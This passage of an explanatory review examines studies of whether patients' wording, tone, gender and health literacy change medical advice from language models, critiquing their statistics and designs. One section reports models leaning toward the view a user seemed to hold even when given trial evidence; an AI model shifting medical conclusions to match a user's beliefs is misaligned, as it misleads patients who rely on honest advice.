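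This fits the paper's finding that the models' overall accuracy did not fall. If the models wrongly recommended less care more often but were just as accurate overall, they must have made fewer errors of other kinds.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions that patients manage at home, but in the paper that figure covers changes in both directions. The paper reports an average increase of about 5 percent in advice to manage at home, and the mean of the nine rows above is only 3.8. In the MIT News article, Gourabathina argues that failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one, which is a good reason to count reductions in care separately from other changes.

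The paper attributes the results to "overall brittleness in the model's behavior" and does not claim that a particular change of style will reliably shift advice in one direction. Typing without capitals led to more wrong advice to stay at home than sounding unsure did, which supports this explanation because it is hard to see a medical reason for the difference.

### Gender and simulated conversations

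The changes affected women's care more than men's. When models advised patients on whether to come in, most of the nine changes made them switch their answers more often for women, recommend less care more often, and wrongly recommend less care more often. Stray spaces, for example, led to about 7 percent more errors for female patients than for male patients. Advice on managing at home was often less stable for men, but a greater share of women were wrongly told to look after themselves. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed gender from the messages and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed, although no model guessed correctly more than 60 percent of the time.

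A separate part of the study used 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient to turn the cases into conversations, and the four models then gave a diagnosis. This part measured diagnostic accuracy rather than advice on seeking care. It also left out dramatic and uncertain language, because clinicians had written the cases, which therefore had no patient's style to alter.

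The other seven changes lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the models read the written case, 7.6 in a full conversation, 6.9 after a single exchange and 7.2 when they read a summary of the conversation. These losses are almost the same, although the paper describes the problem as amplified in conversation. They are also surprisingly large for such small changes. Lowercase alone lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on the written cases. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* found no comparable effect of register when models had complete records.

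### What the rewording leaves untested

None of the nine versions imitates a person with low health literacy. The woman with the rash still asks about a "side effect" of her "treatment", however dramatic or unsure she sounds. Her message never becomes vaguer, loses a medical term or misuses one. Typos and lowercase text come closest to casual typing, but they don't indicate low health literacy, since many doctors type that way too. The experiment shows that style can affect advice about care, but it cannot show how much signals of health literacy affect it.

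The dramatic style is also a caricature. The researchers suggested exclamations such as "good heavens" and "woah" in their instruction to Llama 3 8B, and the rewritten messages were 10 to 15 percent longer than the originals. They checked the rewrites by hand but, as in SPQA, had no neutral rewrite for comparison.

The five changes made by text rules involved no rewriting by a model, but they still altered advice about managing at home by 5.4 to 7.0 points, so rewriting errors can't explain the whole effect. Dramatic language had about twice the effect of these changes, and the extra 6 or 7 points could come from the tone, the added length or lost facts.

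All four models are also old by late 2026, so current ones may respond differently.

### Comparisons with human readers

If a doctor would also change the advice after reading the dramatic version, blaming the model for doing so would be unfair. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, therefore gave 800 texts to 36 medical students and to the same model families. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models did. The researchers also concluded that the students' advice varied less than the models' when gender or style changed.

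The evidence for steadiness is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured it by mutual information, which captures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one:

mutual information = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Here *a* is the answer to the original message, *b* is the answer to the altered one, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. A model that always answers no scores zero, even though its advice never changes. The models in this study almost never recommended managing at home, so they could only score low. An adviser who recommends it for 5 percent of messages can score at most 0.20 (using natural logarithms), even by always giving the same answer to both versions, while one who recommends it for 42 percent can score up to 0.68. The students could therefore have scored higher than the models without being more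 consistent.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used a better measure and more experienced readers. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, judged 2,454 texts. Advice counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians who read the original text. Five models from 2024 and 2025 judged the same kinds of text: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, MedGemma 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and DeepSeek-R1 32B. GPT-4o rewrote the texts and was told to add only one or two words, such as "really" or "maybe", to a sentence. Only messages from OncQA and Reddit had their tone changed.

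Some rewrites may have changed the medical situation they described, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. The table shows the resulting percentage-point changes in the accuracy of advice on whether the patient should come in.

| Adviser | Dramatic tone | Uncertain tone | Gender swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.9 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
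| MedGemma 27B | +0.6 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | −8.1 | −9.4 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −15.7 | −19.9 | −13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −21.4 | −21.8 | −23.1 |

The physicians' row is weak evidence of how steady they are, because the researchers had already removed the cases in which the physicians' majority changed. Those cases made up 9 to 27 percent of the messages with a changed tone, depending on the question. In the full set of Reddit posts, dramatic wording lowered average accuracy over the three questions by 5.0 points for physicians, 5.3 for Llama and 10.1 for GPT-4o. The physicians' drop is probably exaggerated, since their own votes on the originals defined the correct advice. GPT-4o seems less steady than physicians, but the evidence that Llama is less steady is weak.

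For DeepSeek and Qwen, swapping gender lowered accuracy about as much as changing the tone did, so it is doubtful that tone was the cause. Something common to all the rewritten texts may have lowered the scores, but the experiment has no neutral rewrite to test this. The gender column also includes exam cases, so the columns don't cover exactly the same texts. The effect of tone is clearest for GPT-4o, which lost about three times as much accuracy from tone as from gender. MedGemma barely changed, but its advice on coming in was right only about 72 percent of the time before any rewording.

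Models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. But it could also lead models to drop care that the physicians recommended. In one message, a person with stomach pain blames a "somewhat spicy" lunch. When the wording became less certain, all five models began recommending a test or referral that the physicians thought unnecessary. In another, a cancer patient has had pain and difficulty swallowing for a week. The uncertain version changes little more than "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and "a side effect" to "likely a side effect", yet four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and tests. The physicians recommended both for either version.

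### ChatGPT Health and models from 2026

Tests of newer systems have varied other parts of the message. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) changed its language, with 30 runs in each of six languages, and reports emergency-room advice in 30 percent of runs in English and Arabic, 13 percent in Spanish and none in Hindi or Japanese. The model's advice differed even though it rated the severity almost identically in every language, from 7.7 to 8.0.

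*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The study used 60 cases, each written in 16 versions that varied the patient's race, gender and barriers to care, and whether the message played down the symptoms. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. Playing down the symptoms shifted advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). An odds ratio of that size would raise a 5 percent chance to about 38 percent. The effect is not purely one of wording, because a message that calls a symptom minor also makes a claim about the symptom.

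The same 60 cases provide the best available test of wording in 2026 models. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave them to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original cases are tidy first-person reports with exact durations, and half include test results or vital signs. The researchers had a language model rewrite them as patients' messages without adding or removing facts. A physician checked all 60 rewrites and found that eight had changed the urgency or content, so the researchers replaced those.

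The original prompt required the model to choose one of four lettered options, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now, without asking clarifying questions. The researchers varied this format as well as the wording, and counted how often the advice fell within the range accepted in the original study.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice |
|---|---|---|
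| Original | Letter, with the exam-style rules | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% |

When the models answered in free text, they scored about 2 points lower with the patient's wording than with the original. When they answered with a letter, they scored 2.6 points higher with the patient's wording, although the exam-style rules had also been removed. The effect of wording is therefore small, and its direction depends on the answer format. The format had a larger effect, as the models scored 5.7 points higher on the same patients' messages when they answered with a letter than when they answered in free text.

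Some differences between models don't show in the averages. When the models answered patients' messages in free text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9.2 points lower than with the original prompt and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 7.5 points lower, while the scores of GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models did not fall. When the models answered with a letter, GPT-5.3 Instant gained 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one. A weakness in understanding patients' language should have lowered the scores in both formats.

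The emergency figures are even more sensitive to format. Only four of the 60 cases are unambiguous emergencies, so the 52 percent for ChatGPT Health comes from 16 versions of each of those four. In the re-test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that models gave insufficiently urgent advice in 17 percent of responses to the original prompt, 21 percent when they answered patients' messages with a letter, and 50 percent when they answered in free text. All of the insufficiently urgent free-text answers advised care the same day, which the scoring treated as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. In 60 percent of the free-text answers, the models made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report back, but a single-message test gives the patient no chance to reply.

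## Experiments in which the model is given all the facts

A model can give bad advice because the patient left something out or because it misread what the patient wrote. To study misreading alone, researchers include every relevant fact in the prompt and change only the wording. In the largest such experiment, *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (November 2026), Jingsong Xia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University found that wording had almost no effect on the diagnoses of five leading models. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) also kept every fact in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, but the twelve smaller models they tested lost nearly ten points of accuracy.

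### 400 hospital cases in six registers

Xia drew 400 cases from first visits to the outpatient and emergency departments of a university-affiliated hospital, covering 35 common conditions in seven specialties. Each case has six versions: neutral medical-record prose, very polite, low education, anxious, dialect, and high health literacy. The low-education version replaces medical terms with everyday words and breaks up the sentences. The anxious version adds repetition and catastrophizing phrases.

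Before the rewriting, each case got a list of its key facts, including when the symptoms began, what set them off and which important symptoms the patient did not have. Xia rejected any version that changed a fact on the list. Bilingual clinical staff then translated the cases from Chinese into English. Eight models answered every version three times in each language, for a total of 400 × 6 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 115,200 calls. Each answer had to include the most likely diagnosis, up to three alternatives, the next tests and treatment, and any warning signs that need urgent attention.

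The main conclusions cover only five of the models. DeepSeek V4.1 flash and two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 1.5 4B, are left out because they gave the same diagnosis in all three runs for only 58, 27 and 18 percent of cases, respectively, so an effect of wording would be hard to tell from chance. For the other five, the table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the six registers.

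| Model | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English | Same diagnosis in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1% | 98.0–98.9% | 95.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2% | 98.4–99.3% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8% | 97.2–97.7% | 92.0% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0–95.8% | 93.9–95.1% | 83.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3–94.0% | 92.2–94.3% | 79.8% |

Each model's accuracy varied by less than 3 points and did not fall steadily as the wording became less like that of a medical record.

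### How a test can support "no meaningful effect"

An ordinary significance test could not have established this. It measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero, and a small study can easily miss a large difference. If a model diagnoses 18 of 20 cases correctly in clinical wording and 16 of 20 in everyday wording, the difference is not significant, but the data are compatible both with no effect and with a loss of ten points or more. Researchers often overlook this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based the claim on a non-significant result.

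An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin, δ, below which a difference would be too small to matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference, Δ, is at least that large:

Δ ≤ −δ or Δ ≥ δ

This takes two one-sided tests, one for each half of the hypothesis. A researcher who can reject both halves can conclude that the true difference lies inside the margin. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. A small or noisy study produces a wide interval and fails the test, so researchers can't mistake a lack of data for the absence of an effect. Xia used 95 percent intervals, which is slightly stricter.

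A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this happens when a large study measures a very small difference precisely. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the equivalence margin, and they advise researchers to justify it, for example by asking what smallest result would change clinical practice.

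Xia set the equivalence margin for accuracy at 3 percentage points. The largest estimated difference between a register and the neutral version was 2.67 points, within the margin. But for five combinations of model and register, all involving GPT-6.2 Sol or Qwen4-Max, the confidence interval included differences beyond the margin, up to 4.83 points, so equivalence is unproven for those combinations. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon passed. Xia argues that accuracy "is better judged on effect magnitude", which is unconvincing because anyone could say that after a failed equivalence test.

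### The margin of 0.05

The other main outcome was how much the whole answer changed. Xia split each answer into pairs of neighboring characters in Chinese, or words of at least three letters in English, and compared two answers with a formula called the Jaccard coefficient:

similarity = units found in both answers ÷ units found in either answer

When a model answered the same Chinese prompt more than once, the similarity between its answers averaged 0.64. To account for this run-to-run variation, Xia subtracted that figure from the similarity between answers to the neutral version and answers to each other version.

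| Register | Difference from run-to-run similarity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High health literacy | −0.004 | −0.015 to 0.007 |
| Low education | −0.007 | −0.017 to 0.004 |
| Dialect | −0.013 | −0.024 to −0.002 |
| Very polite | −0.015 | −0.026 to −0.004 |
| Anxious | −0.016 | −0.027 to −0.005 |

All five intervals are well inside the margin of 0.05. Three also exclude zero, so polite, anxious and dialect wording changed the answers slightly more than repeating the original question did. All five differences are negative, and any rewording that alters the answers will produce a negative number on this measure, whether the answers get better or worse. The data therefore fit a very small effect better than no effect, although Xia describes the direction of the effects as inconsistent and attributes the pattern to chance.

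The justification for the margin is weak. Xia chose a margin roughly three times the width of the confidence interval around the average of 0.64, which is about 0.015 wide. This width shows how precisely the experiment measured the average. Four times as many cases would roughly halve it without making the models steadier or patients safer. The width is also a result of the experiment, which is odd because Xia describes the margin as set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also takes its margins from the data, but uses them only to state which effect sizes the data rule out. On that reading, Xia's data rule out an average fall in similarity of more than about 0.03.

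It is hard to say what such a fall would mean for a patient. If two Chinese answers each contain 300 different character pairs, a drop from 0.64 to 0.59 means they share about 12 fewer pairs. An instruction to go to a hospital immediately can take four characters, or three pairs. Every answer could therefore lose a short warning and the drop could still be within the 0.05 margin.

### A false alarm from keyword matching

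Xia also scored the same answers by a common method, counting how many keywords from the list of facts appeared in each answer. The five leading models retained 37.1 percent of keywords with neutral wording and 30.3 percent with low-education wording. The drop was highly significant, and a study that used only this measure could have concluded that uneducated patients get less information.

Most of the drop came from the main symptom, where retention fell from 40.4 to 10.7 percent. For accompanying symptoms it hardly changed (54.1 against 54.8 percent). Xia attributes the drop to the models repeating the patient's words. The list might contain "retrosternal crushing pain", but a model that has read a low-education message tends to write "a heavy pressure in the chest", so a keyword search counts the symptom as lost. This error always favors wording that resembles the list, so a larger sample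 would not remove it. The high-literacy version fits this explanation because it lost no keywords, despite being about 41 percent longer than the neutral one. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes the same problem in scoring doctors' notes, where "burning chest sensation" may correctly become "heartburn".

This is convincing for the main symptom, but less so for some of the other facts. Retention fell from 23.1 to 18.0 percent for when the symptoms began, and from 30.1 to 25.8 percent for important absent symptoms. Rephrasing, such as "a fortnight" for "two weeks", may explain these drops, but Xia does not report having anyone read the answers to separate rephrased facts from missing ones. Keyword retention was also a strange measure here, because the prompt never asked the models to repeat the facts.

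The false alarm does not explain the literacy effect in MIRA, because the judge there scored meaning against a checklist and could not penalize an answer for simple language alone.

### What the similarity score can miss

Xia recommends that researchers have people, or a model trained to compare meanings, judge the answers instead of relying on matching words. But Xia's own "semantic similarity" is a count of matching characters or words. In English, "stop warfarin and start aspirin" and "stop aspirin and start warfarin" would score 1, the maximum. The English score also ignores the word "no" because it is too short. The Chinese score reflects word order slightly, but reversing a recommendation would still remove only a few matching pairs of characters.

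Other studies show that this weakness matters in practice. *RadSEM* (2026) tested ways to score radiology reports. In 61 percent of comparisons, a standard word-overlap measure gave reports with inverted findings a higher score than reports that described the abnormalities as normal, although the inverted reports were meant to be worse. Yun and colleagues used the Jaccard formula to measure how much the names, citations and numbers in their models' answers overlapped. Changing a question from positive to negative made all eight models' conclusions agree less often, but for GPT-5.1 these overlaps fell by no more than 0.02.

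The keyword results also suggest that the similarity score isn't sensitive enough. Low-education wording cut retention of the main symptom's keywords by 30 points but lowered similarity by only 0.007. If renaming the main symptom barely changes the score, a missing warning sign probably wouldn't change it much either.

The evidence on the diagnoses is stronger. Xia compared Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to the neutral and low-education versions of all 400 cases. The text of the main diagnosis changed in 22 cases, or 5.5 percent, and Xia judged each change to be a matter of detail. Chance alone would produce about as many changes. Gemini's three runs on identical wording disagreed in 8 percent of cases, and when three runs disagree, at least two of the three possible pairs differ. Two runs on the same wording would therefore differ in 5.3 to 8 percent of cases. The recommended tests, treatments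 and warning signs had no comparable check, and the only evidence on them is the similarity score.

### Why wording had little room to matter

The cases were easy. A typical history was about 106 Chinese characters long, yet the five models matched the hospital's diagnosis more than 91 percent of the time. Xia limits the conclusion to common conditions with typical symptoms and complete information.

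Each prompt also named the hospital department. The 35 conditions were spread across seven departments, about five in each. The models did not have that list, but "cardiology" is still a strong hint about what is causing a heavy pressure in the chest. Someone typing at home has no such label and may not know whether the pressure comes from the heart, the stomach or a pulled muscle.

More importantly, the original histories record patients' answers to a doctor who asked when the pain started, what brought it on and whether it spread. The rewritten versions keep all the answers but put them in a patient's voice. This is the right way to isolate register, but people with low health literacy often don't know which facts to mention, and no version in this experiment leaves out an important one.

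The models also had to give a diagnosis in a fixed format, whereas a patient usually needs an explanation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether models explain less to people who sound uninformed, which is what Xu and colleagues found in MIRA. Xia presents the study as a complement to the work of Omar and colleagues, whose system had to question the patient, which seems fair.

### Exam cases retold in patients' voices

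Singh and colleagues started from 1,000 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A Gemini model retold each one in three voices, one clinical, one shaped by worries about money and work, and one shaped by family, tradition and bodily metaphor. An automatic check confirmed that the retellings kept every fact, and three physicians found nothing missing or altered in 300 of the retellings. Twelve open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, mostly from 2024 and 2025, then picked a diagnosis, treatment or test from a list.

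The models' average accuracy was 63.5 percent with the clinical voice, 54.6 percent with the money-and-work voice and 53.1 percent with the family-and-tradition voice. Every model did worse with both patients' voices than with the clinical one, and the larger models lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

One case is a 53-year-old shopkeeper with Pick's disease, a dementia that changes behavior and language. Of the 11 models whose answers Singh and colleagues list, eight diagnosed him correctly when the case was written in the clinical voice, and two did in each of the other voices. Most of the wrong answers were Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations. In the family-and-tradition version the man says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and Singh and colleagues think the models mistook this denial for a symptom. That can't fully explain the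 errors, because the models made the same mistakes in the money-and-work version, where he says plainly that he "ain't seeing things" and the text ends with the complete original case.

The retellings differ in more than voice. The patients' versions average 261 and 301 words, against 117 for the clinical one, and most of them add a medically relevant detail such as a home remedy. Gemini also wrote them at a higher temperature. Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences and found that the loss of accuracy did not depend on length or on the number of added details. In 84 of the money-and-work versions, the complete original case followed the patient's story, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice. But they had no neutral retelling of the same length and temperature, so they rightly do not attribute the loss to register alone.

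The conflict with Xia is probably only partly explained by these models being much weaker. MedGemma 1.5 4B, one of the small models that Xia set aside, varied by only 3.4 points over the six registers in Chinese, while another 4-billion-parameter MedGemma lost 13 points in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Differences between the texts may matter more. Exam questions often depend on one detail that separates two similar diseases, and the retellings in patients' voices bury that detail in a long story. Xia's low-education versions were almost exactly as long as the neutral ones. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on the exam retellings would show how much of the loss remains in a leading model.

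An earlier experiment also found that everyday language lowered models' scores, though only slightly for the best model. In *Am I eligible?*, Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2025) rewrote 50 patient profiles in everyday language and had four open-weight models decide whether each patient qualified for particular clinical trials. The scores, which account for both wrong and missed matches, ranged from 64.7 to 73.1 with medical language and from 56.5 to 71.8 with patients' language. Some of the loss may come from the rewriting, which in one case turned "ALS" into "sclerosis", a word readers could easily take to mean multiple sclerosis, a different disease.

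### Questions answered from fixed trial summaries

Yun and colleagues kept the facts constant by including the trial abstracts from a published review, usually about five, with each question. The model wrote a short answer, and the judge decided whether it meant that the treatment increased the outcome, decreased it, made no difference or had an uncertain effect.

Framing had the clearest effect, lowering agreement by about four percentage points overall. Even when given the evidence, the models leaned towards what the user seemed to believe. The effect was larger in four-turn conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, for instance by mentioning a friend's good or bad experience. Agreement fell from 78.4 to 70.7 percent in these conversations and from 75.4 to 72.4 percent for single questions.

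Using plain terms made no such difference. Yun and colleagues replaced the names of the treatment and condition with words at about a fifth-grade reading level in two of the question types, "How effective is X for Y?" and "Does X work for Y?"

| Terms in the question | Same question asked twice | Positive and negative question |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Plain | 75.5% | 71.9% |

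Yun and colleagues report this difference as non-significant, but the standard error in their regression also implies that agreement differs by at most about 1.2 points between the two styles. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because many questions share the same abstracts.

However, every percentage in the table comes from comparing two answers to technical questions or two answers to plain ones. Yun and colleagues never compared the answer to a technical question with the answer to its plain version. Suppose a model told everyone who used the technical name that a drug works, and everyone who used plain words that the evidence is uncertain. It would score 100 percent in both rows. The experiment shows that answers to plain questions are as stable as answers to technical ones, but they could still be different or worse.

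They could well be different, because some of the plain questions are much less specific. "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" The plain version no longer names the treatment, and it replaces a rare, aggressive tumor with a group of cancers. The instructions for simplifying terms included an example that changes the drug name amifostine to "medicine", which would produce the question "Does medicine work for dry mouth?"

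The models could give a useful answer to that question only because the abstracts in the prompt named the drug and the disease. Yun and colleagues suggest that the shared abstracts may be why plain wording did no harm, and they caution that a system that searches with the patient's own words might find different documents.

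## Tests in which the system must question the patient or search

A chatbot that interviews a patient gets only what the patient mentions, not a complete case, and each answer affects what it asks next. If a man says that his chest hurts when he climbs stairs, the chatbot will probably ask about his heart, but if he says only that his chest feels funny, it may ask about heartburn, and the stairs may never come up. The patient's wording similarly affects what a system finds when it searches.

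In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia argues that language carries information when the model receives a complete record, but is the means of obtaining information when the model has to ask. Xia uses this distinction to explain the conflict with Omar and colleagues, who reported in the *American Journal of Medicine* in 2026 that patients' communication style changes the advice an AI agent gives. In Xia's view, the patient's manner changed what their agent asked next. Xia adds that Omar and colleagues compared few registers and did not separate changes in the diagnosis from changes in the wording of the advice. The second criticism is serious, because a patient may lose nothing if only the wording changes.

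### An aid for choosing antidepressants

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens to the facts. The researchers tested an aid that recommends an antidepressant to people with major depression. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, interviews the patient about their illness, past antidepressants, current medicines and procedures such as psychotherapy. A separate statistical model then estimates how likely the patient is to respond to each drug. That model was trained on the records of 58,446 people with major depression in All of Us, a US research program.

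The statistical model accepts only a fixed vocabulary of standard medical terms, so the aid has to convert whatever the patient says into those terms.

GPT-4.1 also played the patients. The researchers created 60 medical profiles with about eight features each, such as age, diagnoses and medicines. GPT-4.1 presented each profile in five styles. Three represented limited, functional and proficient health literacy, and the other two imitated the way people with depression or severe health anxiety tend to speak. In some of the 500 conversations, the patient was also distracted or hostile.

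When asked about medication, a patient with proficient literacy might report taking 20 milligrams of fluoxetine a day. One with functional literacy might say they take Prozac, a brand name for the same drug, and one with limited literacy might mention only "my morning pill for my nerves".

### What happens to the morning pill

To convert such a phrase, the aid first uses a search program to find candidates, the vocabulary terms closest to it in meaning. A language model then picks one, and only that term goes to the statistical model. If the right drug is among the candidates but the language model picks a different one, the statistical model bases its estimate on a medicine the patient doesn't take.

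The table shows how often the right term came first, by level of health literacy. The middle two rows are calculated from the published figures by subtraction.

| Where the right term ended up | Limited | Functional | Proficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, and passed on | 47.6% | 69.6% | 81.9% |
| In the top 20, but not first | 23.9% | 13.5% | 3.3% |
| Below the top 20 | 16.5% | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| Not retrieved at all | 12.0% | 8.8% | 10.2% |

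For patients with limited literacy, the aid passed on the right term less than half the time, 34.3 percentage points less often than for patients with proficient literacy. Facts the aid missed entirely (the last row) account for only 1.8 of those points, so it missed facts about as often with both groups. Most of the gap arose after the patient had mentioned a fact, when the aid matched it to the wrong term. Xia describes a slightly different problem, in which the wording changes the questions.

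The middle column, functional literacy, is not quite comparable with the others, because the design implies that about two-thirds of its conversations involved a distracted or hostile patient, compared with a quarter at the other two levels. The comparison between limited and proficient literacy doesn't have this problem.

The errors carried through to the recommendations. Shawon and colleagues scored these by F1, which combines two proportions. Precision (P) is the share of the system's recommendations that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the right recommendations that the system makes:

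F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

A perfect system has an F1 of 1. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.1 gives an F1 of 0.18. Among cooperative patients, the aid's F1 was 0.73 for those with proficient literacy and 0.48 for those with limited literacy.

It is hard to tell how much harm this difference would cause. The statistical model counts a patient as responding to a drug if they took it for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another antidepressant. Shawon and colleagues acknowledge that people also stay on a drug because their insurance covers it or because nobody reviews the prescription. But they point out that it takes six to twelve weeks to tell whether an antidepressant works, so a patient could spend that long on a poor choice before anyone noticed. They consider the gap manageable if a clinician supervises the aid and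 more dangerous if patients use it alone.

### How much of the gap belongs to the language model

If the right term had been chosen whenever it was among the top 20 candidates, accuracy would have been 71.5 percent for limited literacy and 85.2 percent for proficient literacy, and the gap would have been 13.7 points instead of 34.3. So about 60 percent of the gap arises because the right term was among the top 20 but not first, and the rest because it was further down or missing.

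Not all of the 60 percent can be attributed to the language model. The published ranks don't cleanly separate the search program's ordering from the language model's pick. More importantly, some phrases don't contain the answer. "My morning pill for my nerves" could mean fluoxetine, sertraline or several other drugs, and better term matching can't determine which. The low-literacy version therefore loses information, the drug's name, as well as the clinical wording. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains models on simulated consultations, a patient with low health literacy may likewise say "the little white heart pill" where another would say "atenolol 50 mg".

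A pharmacist who heard this would ask for the name on the bottle. The aid's language model conducts the interview and could ask too, so when the name is missing, it is partly because the model didn't ask. Shawon and colleagues list prompts for clarification among the possible fixes.

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check that its simulated patients don't invent symptoms or medicines. The program looks up each statement in a database of medical terms and compares the results with the patient's record. It can accept "I take my blood pressure pill" if the record lists a drug of that class. On 200 statements labeled by experts, it caught 90 percent of the inventions, and 93 percent of the statements it flagged were inventions. Its task was easier than that of the antidepressant aid, which had to work out the drug from the phrase, because it only had to decide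 whether a phrase fitted a known record.

The 34-point gap is therefore best treated as specific to this system, which combines a 2025 model with a rule that keeps one term and discards the others. A newer model that reasoned over the whole conversation would probably recover some of the lost terms, but it would still have to ask for any name the patient hadn't given.

### How far to trust the simulated patients

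GPT-4.1 simulated the patients in the antidepressant study, so the result depends on how well it imitated real ones. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from a different company, judged 8,210 of the medical facts that the simulated patients expressed and rated 96.6 percent accurate. Among cooperative patients, accuracy was nearly the same for those with limited literacy (98.4 percent) and proficient literacy (98.7 percent).

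This seems to show that the patients gave the same information in different words, but the standard for accuracy was loose enough that answers could score high and still lose information. A patient who said "happy pills" for Prozac could count as accurate because the core meaning survived. A human listener might well agree, but the statistical model needs the name of a drug, and "happy pills" could mean any of a dozen.

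The researchers also tested whether the checkers could detect errors. They replaced 292 facts with close but different ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension". Two people, a nurse and someone with a psychology degree, labeled these along with about 1,500 unaltered facts. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 overall but only 0.30 on the altered facts. The model judge had similar trouble, so small distortions in what the patients said could easily have gone unnoticed.

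The literacy levels also differ in more than vocabulary. The replies had average reading grade levels of 3.6, 7.6 and 11.9, a much wider spread than in most paired rewordings. The instructions for limited literacy called for hesitation, vague quantities and little elaboration unless prompted. The experiment therefore measures what happens to a certain type of patient, but not how much of the effect comes from plain words.

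GPT-4.1 played both the simulated patient and the aid, which is another reason for doubt. The researchers removed the simulator's hidden labels before the aid saw each reply, so the aid couldn't read the answers from them. But a model may be unusually good at understanding its own euphemisms, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one. The patient and the aid may also miss the same things. And a simulated patient can't fetch the bottle, as many real people would.

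Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analyzed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and developed a better simulator, which controls medical content, emotion, conversational strategy and communication style separately. When 15 people tried to tell its conversations from real ones, they were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Using five types of patient and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians, they found that communication style can significantly change how urgent four language models rate a case. This makes it less likely that such effects come only from crude simulation. It doesn't prove that a simulated patient with low health literacy behaves like a real one, since a conversation can look real without being typical of such patients.

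### Diagnosis by interview

The antidepressant aid has an unusual design. In other systems, a language model asks the questions and makes the diagnosis itself. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from 2024 to early 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They turned 1,387 cases from medical exams and a journal into structured records. Each model diagnosed the cases twice, once from the full record and once by interviewing a patient played by a DeepSeek model, with at most 20 turns.

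Models were much less accurate when they had to question the patient. Accuracy ranged from 33 to 72 percent with the full record and from 17 to 42 percent after an interview, and individual models lost between 13 and 39 points. Accuracy in the interviews also differed by 7 to 8 points between patients with the lowest and highest levels of education, even though their records were the same, which is a large difference when even the best model was right only 42 percent of the time. Poor fluency in the language also lowered accuracy, while the patient's emotional tone had only modest effects.

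One of their cases is a patient with heart failure. In the less educated version, the patient mentions eating too much salt, and the model diagnoses a vague stomach complaint. In the more educated version, the patient begins with rapid weight gain and swelling, which leads the model to ask about breathlessness when lying down or at night, and it reaches the right diagnosis. The opening facts determine the later questions, as Xia describes. But the two versions differ in which facts the patient mentions first as well as in register. Real patients differ in that way too, and doctors have to cope with it.

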